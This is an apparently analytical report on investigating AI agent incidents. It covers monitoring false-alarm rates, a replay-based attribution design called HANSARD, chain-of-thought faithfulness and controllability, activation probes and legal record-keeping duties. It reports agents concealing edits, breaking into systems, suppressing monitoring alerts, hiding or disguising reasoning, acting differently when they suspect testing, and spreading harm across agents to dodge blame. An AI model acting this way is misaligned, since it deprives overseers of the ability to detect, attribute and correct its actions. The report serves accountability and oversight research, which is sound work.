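| Mistake | A command that also deleted unrelated files, followed by an attempt to restore them | An agent could delete extra files as cover |
| Injected instruction | A document with the hidden text, which the agent opened before 16:20 | The agent may have read the text and ignored it |
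| Concealment | Attempts to remove other records of the price edit, or a false account of the deletion | Routine cleanup can remove several records at once |

Gruber and Hilgert call this work interpretive because it relates known traces to each other and recovers no new ones. They sort an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those nobody can classify. An action that follows an injected instruction doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because someone other than the user instructed the agent.

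They also found that when an OpenClaw agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the task as a message from the user. An investigator who read only that transcript could blame a person for something an agent wrote.

Even if the cause of the deletion were known, the log would not establish who is responsible. If hidden text caused it, the outsider who wrote the text is an obvious candidate, but so is the company, because it let an agent that reads outside documents delete files. If the agent made a mistake, responsibility may depend on who gave it such broad permissions.

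In the UK test in July, AISI had the transcript of the agent that attacked a project on GitHub, so there is little doubt about what the agent did. Its reasons are less clear. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and called its early findings on this point mixed. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

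### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Of the four explanations, ordinary cleanup must be far more common than concealment, which matters a great deal when a company searches for misconduct automatically.

Suppose a developer has 100 million transcripts, and 100 of them contain real misconduct. An automated check catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the flagged transcripts contain no misconduct.

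Now the developer runs a second, independent check on the flagged transcripts only. It also catches 90% of real cases, and it wrongly flags one innocent transcript in 1,000.

| | Real cases flagged | Innocent transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After both checks | 81 | About 10 | 89% |

The odds that a transcript shows misconduct start at about one to a million. The first check multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.0001, or 9,000, and the second by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which brings them to about eight to one in favor of misconduct. That justifies careful human review but not yet an accusation, because about one flag in nine is wrong.

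But this approach misses 19 of the 100 real cases. The developer could instead run both checks on everything and investigate anything that either check flags. That would find 99 of the 100 real cases, but with about 110,000 false alarms.

The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. If both look for the same suspicious phrases, then when one wrongly flags a transcript, the other often will too. Suppose the second check wrongly flags one in ten of the innocent transcripts that the first flagged, instead of one in 1,000. About 1,000 false alarms then remain, and only about 7% of the flags are correct. Two language models reading the same transcript probably make many of the same errors. A check of the kernel's event log or the network log should share fewer errors with a model that reads the transcript.

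Real monitoring produces few serious alerts, though the published counts omit much of the information needed for the calculation. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests. No real run set off an alert at the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but employees presumably report the conspicuous cases.

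A different organization can also provide a second check. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four break-ins independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins.

### Harm that no single agent caused

Causes are harder to work out when several agents share a task. Suppose agents A and B both have the job of clearing old files. A deletes the list of price changes at 16:20. At 16:30, B finds nothing to delete and stops. The usual test of whether an agent caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without that agent. By this test, neither agent caused the deletion, because B would have deleted the list if A had not been there, and A would have deleted it with or without B.

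Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have made no difference. They call this attribution laundering.

HANSARD, published in August 2026, is designed to help investigate misbehavior by AI agents. It records what agents do at five points outside their reach and saves what an investigator needs to rerun the events: the model version, the random settings and every answer the tools returned. The investigator replays the events many times with one agent's action removed, using the saved answers instead of calling the tools again so that the replays have no real effects.

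For any group of agents S, the replays give an effect

v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm with S removed)

If v(S) is 1, removing the group always prevents the harm. If it is 0, removing the group makes no difference. HANSARD then compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

ρ = (v(all) − the sum of v(each agent)) / v(all)

With A and B, removing both saves the file, so v(all) = 1. Removing either one alone doesn't, so v(A) = v(B) = 0, and

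ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1

A value near 1 means that the combination of agents produced the harm and that no single agent was decisive.

| How the harm came about | v(all) | v(A) | v(B) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent would have caused it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A caused it and B was irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both had to act, one after the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Even when ρ is high, another kind of replay can show that A's deleting the file mattered. The investigator removes only A and holds B to what it actually did, which was nothing. The file survives, so A counts as a cause. HANSARD reports this result along with the number of agents whose inaction the investigator had to hold fixed, in this case one.

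The measure can mislead when agents have different roles. Suppose a third agent, C, must unlock the folder before A or B can delete anything. Removing only C prevents the harm, but removing only A or only B doesn't, so ρ = (1 − 1) / 1 = 0. This is also the value when one agent acts alone, even though A and B are still interchangeable here.

HANSARD also calculates each agent's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit or blame in a group. The agents are removed one by one in every possible order, and each agent's share of the blame is the fraction of orders in which its removal is the first to prevent the harm. C gets two thirds of the blame and A and B get a sixth each, a difference that ρ does not show. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in such mixed cases.

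The paper reports no test of HANSARD, which is still only a design. Nobody has calibrated ρ against incidents with known causes. A warning based on interchangeable agents might also go off constantly, since engineers often run spare copies of a program for reliability.

The replays may be the weakest part. In the replay without A, B tries to delete a file it never touched in the real run, so there is no saved answer for that command. If the agent runs on a company's closed model, the company may have changed the model since the incident. Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text the model was given. Sardianos and colleagues call the validity of replay the largest gap in their design.

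### Limits on what an investigator may claim

HANSARD ties each kind of claim to a minimum standard of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may offer |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the records | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one trusted recorder, with proof that nothing recorded is altered or missing | A description of what the record contains, and advice on repairs |
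| E2 | The same, with replays that support a cause | A claim about what caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, with independent recorders in different organizations that agree | A claim that names a person or organization |

The highest tier an investigation can reach depends on preparations made before the incident. The company deploying the agents publishes a signed statement of which channels it records and what it saves for replays. If it sealed nothing, every finding stays at tier E0.

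This rule is useful for the deleted file. A sealed kernel log would support the claim that the agent's process deleted the file, but not that a user is to blame. But the rule seems too strict if taken literally. If neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had sealed its logs in advance, the reconstruction of the July intrusion would count as a hypothesis, even though two companies' records matched across thousands of actions. Casey's scale is more sensible there because it rates evidence higher when independent sources agree.

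HANSARD considers separately who is answerable. It follows the chain of delegation from the agents to the people and organizations they acted for, and considers what each could have foreseen and prevented, but it gives no verdict. Sardianos and colleagues cite a comparison by Saxena and colleagues (2026) in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

### Chain of thought as evidence of intent

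None of this shows whether the agent deleted the file to hide its price edit. The most direct evidence would be its chain of thought. If the agent wrote at 16:19 that the list would give it away, most investigators would consider the matter nearly settled. If it wrote that the folder needed tidying, they should give that less weight, because an agent with something to hide might write the same.

Even if the harness stores an agent's explanations where the agent cannot edit them, the model still writes every word. HANSARD therefore keeps the explanations in its records but never treats them as proof of a cause.

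Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which the text can fail to match the model's actual reasoning:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words.

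Different flaws in a model's stated reasoning call for different tests. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the model admits using it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether hidden content was lost. Gruber and Hilgert cite two papers from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, as evidence that models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers.

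Deliberate control of the text seemed a smaller worry at first. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much greater control. In its tests, a model had to follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, while solving a problem. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the question, GPT-6 Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

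According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found no such increase in Gemini 4 Argon after controlling for length, and Anthropic found a slight one in Claude Mythos 5.1.

Astra's reasoning was less informative even when nobody had asked it to hide anything. It was often shorter and sometimes empty. In one coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, but an investigator who read only Astra's reasoning might still mistake cheating for an innocent design choice.

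OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. That limits long, complicated schemes, but it matters less for the deleted file, because deleting a file takes one short command and hardly any reasoning.

When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, monitors given the model's actions caught far more of the sabotage than monitors given only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost none of it. But in tests without such instructions, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions. So it makes sense to read the chain of thought alongside external records, and to trust the records when the two conflict about what happened.

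A chain of thought that contains the evidence can also mislead a monitor that doesn't understand it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and the correct answer. The jury had to grade the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect in 59 cases. It chose the right one of the three grades 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, it recognized only four of 34 incorrect ones. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

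Many investigators won't see the original text, since several providers release only summaries. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, and may drop hesitation and changes of mind. Those details might distinguish a mistake from a plan.

### Reading a model's activations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. One option is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic did this for early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, with two main tools. One picks out features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers associate with a concept such as cheating. The other, an activation verbalizer, is a model that describes activations in words.

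These tools gave useful evidence about the Mythos Preview episode in which a search accidentally revealed a forbidden answer. No worrying features were active while the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign of a genuine accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. Features for avoiding suspicion then became active as the model widened its confidence interval. The company needs to make the same distinction for its deleted file, between a mistake and what an agent does after noticing one.

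The evidence that this was an accident is weaker, because Anthropic's features came from one layer of the model, about two thirds of the way through. The absence of a warning sign in that layer doesn't prove that the model had no bad intention.

An active feature can also mislead. In one training exercise, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model chose this solution, although the solution was valid. In the episode with the blocked permission, features for evasion and secrecy were active while the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this as the model representing its action as getting around a check, but not as wrong.

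Strengthening a feature can make a model less likely to do what the feature is named after. Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code in a run where the model had been searching for passwords. The model searched less and often refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the idea no longer came up. The feature can therefore be active whether the model is about to break a rule or about to stop.

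A more basic limitation is that Anthropic trained the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so it is closely related to the model it is used to interpret. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's output may include made-up details, and gives that output more credence when the same idea recurs in it at several points in the text.

Li and colleagues found another reason for caution. They trained simple programs to detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning contained certain steps. These programs did well, but programs given only the text did about as well, so the activations had not clearly added anything. When they removed one of the patterns they found in the activations, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed patterns chosen at random. The pattern apparently had some influence on the answer, but not much more than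 the random patterns did.

One advantage of activations over the chain of thought is that the model doesn't phrase them for a reader. They can also help screen transcripts. Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, had Claude discard groups where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and then reviewed the worst by hand. It says it never used the features directly as a training signal, which should help keep them informative.

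But the model under investigation produces these activations, and usually only its developer can read them. An outsider has to trust the developer's choice of features, the labels it gave them and its account of which were active. In the case of the deleted file, an active concealment feature would be a good reason to look for other missing records, but it would not be enough to establish a motive.

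### Testing a motive by changing it

Investigators could also test a motive without relying on the model's words or activations, by replaying the billing agent's run from 16:15 many times, half with the price edit in the file and half without it. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 40 of 50 replays with the edit and in 8 of 50 without it. The edit evidently affects whether the agent deletes the file, and this favors concealment as the explanation over a general instruction or a careless command.

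Such a test has the same problems as HANSARD's replays. It measures what the model tends to do, not why it acted as it did that day. The model may also recognize the replay as a test. In Anthropic's staged tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it thought it was being evaluated, mostly without saying so, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. An agent that suspects a test might leave the file alone in every replay, even if it had deleted the original to hide its edit.

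## Who should hold the records, and what does the law require?

An agent may be unable to alter a log kept on a separate machine, but the log usually belongs to the company that built the agent. Outside investigators may never see it, because the company may prefer to keep it private. A plaintiff could use the log in a lawsuit, and rivals could learn from it how the company trains its models.

### The terms of METR's inquiry

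METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do with a developer's records when the developer sets the terms. Wijk and colleagues published those terms with their findings.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Two days at OpenAI's offices, which OpenAI twice extended, to six in all |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents and the attack, from 26 June to 13 July |
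| Data | Datasets that OpenAI assembled; METR could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in general; OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

There is a good case for this arrangement. OpenAI invited the investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth. A court order would probably have taken much longer. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions in their first draft about how it had chosen the data. It invited them again after they wrote in their second draft that the data were incomplete, and supplied the much broader set on which the published findings are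 mostly based.

The weaknesses mostly come from OpenAI's control over the questions and the evidence. The scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and the later break-in to its systems, so METR could not examine why staff had let the tests continue after the early alerts. METR also could not run replays that might test a motive, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

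METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this without seeing the removed material.

METR also depends on companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

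### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping and incident reporting. It calls a company that develops an AI system a provider, and an organization that uses one a deployer. Its logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and border control, and those built into certain regulated products. The rules would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the billing agent.

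| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
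| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Document serious incidents and report them without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

The logging duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and the 2028 date to systems inside regulated products.

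The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but it specifies little about what the logs must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight.

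None of the five articles mentions tamper evidence or requires anyone to store logs outside the company. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't mention logs, though a regulator might extend the requirement to them. A provider could apparently satisfy the wording of Article 12 even if its high-risk agent could edit its own log.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which is also short for this purpose. Anthropic did not find its fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August. By then, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left from the break-in. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, which matters when an agent runs on a customer's machines and the provider has no logs of its own.

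The European Commission's *Article 73* comes closest to protecting evidence. It requires a provider to investigate after an incident, but until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The reporting deadline drops to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or, as Latham & Watkins add, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors poorly has more time to report.

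artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, part of an online guide to the law, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. The article probably has little effect before December 2027, however, because it applies only to high-risk systems and most of the rules for those are not yet in force.

Article 55 matters more for agents like those of July. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice from 2025 to show that they comply. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and asks companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but these provisions help only once somebody has noticed the incident.

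Technical standards could supply what the articles leave out. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking about AI agents as preliminary.

### Requests from the European Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

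By October, the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them formal requests for more. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts this from a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests to AI companies covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organization based in the EU.

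The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an investigation could start in December or slip to January. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

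The Commission may not have the power to pursue these cases, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures. If the lawyers are right, the Act's evidence rules would not apply to internal research, where the best-documented intrusions occurred.

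### Subpoenas and a lawsuit in the United States

As a first step, 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter came two weeks after OpenAI copied the agents' message board. It could protect only records that still existed, not the parts of transcripts that resets had already erased.

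Alabama followed on 24 August with a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to produce all documents about the intrusion and the tests behind it, including every earlier version. It also covers any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. This helps check that the records are complete, because the company has to account for gaps. But it doesn't fit agents perfectly, because there may have been no person responsible when a reset wiped the end of a transcript.

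The subpoena's format is meant for office files. By default, OpenAI must supply documents as page images with searchable text, with no more than 1,000 images per folder. If each of the 1,300 transcripts METR examined had two million tokens, or roughly 3,000 pages, together they would come to 3.9 million images in 3,900 folders. An investigator would much rather have the original files and their hashes.

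California announced an investigation in September, served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the cases. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

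No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to share information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published.

If the complaint is accurate, METR received far better evidence than the state did. OpenAI may have been more open with METR because METR had agreed to redactions and could not penalize the company, while anything OpenAI gives California may be used in court. If so, voluntary access works best for investigators who have the least power to act on what they find. The lawsuit could change this, since a court can order a company to produce records and punish it for destroying them.

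### Choosing a custodian

Before anything goes wrong, companies could also decide who will keep the records. Each of the four main candidates has a different conflict of interest or practical problem.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the full transcripts and understands them | May withhold or alter evidence against itself |
| Cloud provider | Can log machines and networks from outside the agent's environment | Depends on the developer as a customer, and may be an investor in it |
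| Auditor | Can compare records from several companies | May depend on developers for access or income |
| Regulator | Can have a legal right to demand records | May lack staff, and would hold many companies' secrets |

The developer has to keep a copy in any case, because its staff need the records to notice trouble. But its network may not be safe from its agents. According to Boone's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. This is more serious than the incidents on METR's earlier list, where no agent had effectively disabled a monitor. A copy held elsewhere would protect the records from both the agent and the developer.

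A cloud provider is well placed to record network connections and when machines start and stop. It usually can't read encrypted messages between an agent and a model, so its logs would supplement the transcripts but not replace them. Providers also vary in how independent they are from AI developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, for example, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A developer that runs agents in its own data center has no outside provider to keep these records.

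Auditors may soon see more of OpenAI's testing as it happens. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If the evaluators keep their own copy of the records, they could later use it to check what OpenAI gives to others. If they can only view the records on OpenAI's screens, they are in much the same position as METR.

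Regulators have the strongest powers. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission can ask for technical records, examine models and question staff. But before those powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández wrote that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on safety. In July, Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 people. Even the larger team couldn't read a meaningful share of the transcripts that AI companies produce.

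A public body can have a conflict of interest too. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test in which an agent attacked a GitHub project, so it held the evidence of its own mistake. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day and published a 35-page technical report, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That was a good response, but the institute chose what to publish, as a company would.

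Dividing the record-keeping seems better than giving everything to one custodian. The developer could keep the full transcripts and register each run with an outsider, sending a number when the run starts and a hash when it ends. The outsider would learn how many runs there were but nothing about their contents. If a regulator demanded run 4,812, the developer couldn't deny that it took place, and an altered transcript wouldn't match the hash. The developer could still fail to register a run, so the outsider should compare the registered runs with the cloud provider's record of which machines were in use.

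This scheme would give the state a complete list of runs to ask about, but it wouldn't resolve California's dispute over the number of incidents, because the list wouldn't show in which runs the company lost control.

### Privacy, secrets and cost

A central store of full transcripts would be dangerous. Transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks and stolen passwords, and ordinary transcripts contain whatever users told the agent. A thief who broke in would get all of this at once and could destroy evidence about every company in the store. Regulators can avoid most of this risk by requesting individual transcripts during an investigation, provided developers must keep them until then.

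Keeping records longer also conflicts with privacy law, which generally tells companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Article 19 gives way to data protection law on this point. Tamper evidence doesn't have to prevent deletion, however. A recorder can build its chain from a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ H(entry_i))

The company can then delete an entry's text but keep its hash, and the rest of the chain still passes the check. Everyone can see that the company removed something and where. If the deleted text was short, such as a name, someone might guess it by hashing likely candidates until one matches. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text.

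Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence. A rival could use a model's raw chain of thought to train its own model, so OpenAI's limit on quotations protected a real commercial interest. But the same passages were among the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did. Giving an investigator confidential access and then publishing a limited version is a reasonable compromise if someone other than the developer decides what to cut.

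Storage costs very little by comparison. At four bytes a token, a transcript of two million tokens takes up eight megabytes, which would cost about a fifth of a cent to store for a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. Network logs are larger. At the busy evening rate that Casey measured at Yale, and 100 bytes an entry, a full day of router logs would take up about two gigabytes, and six months of logs at that rate would cost about $7 a month to store.

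Reading the records is far more expensive. In METR's inquiry, the computing came to roughly $300 for each transcript.
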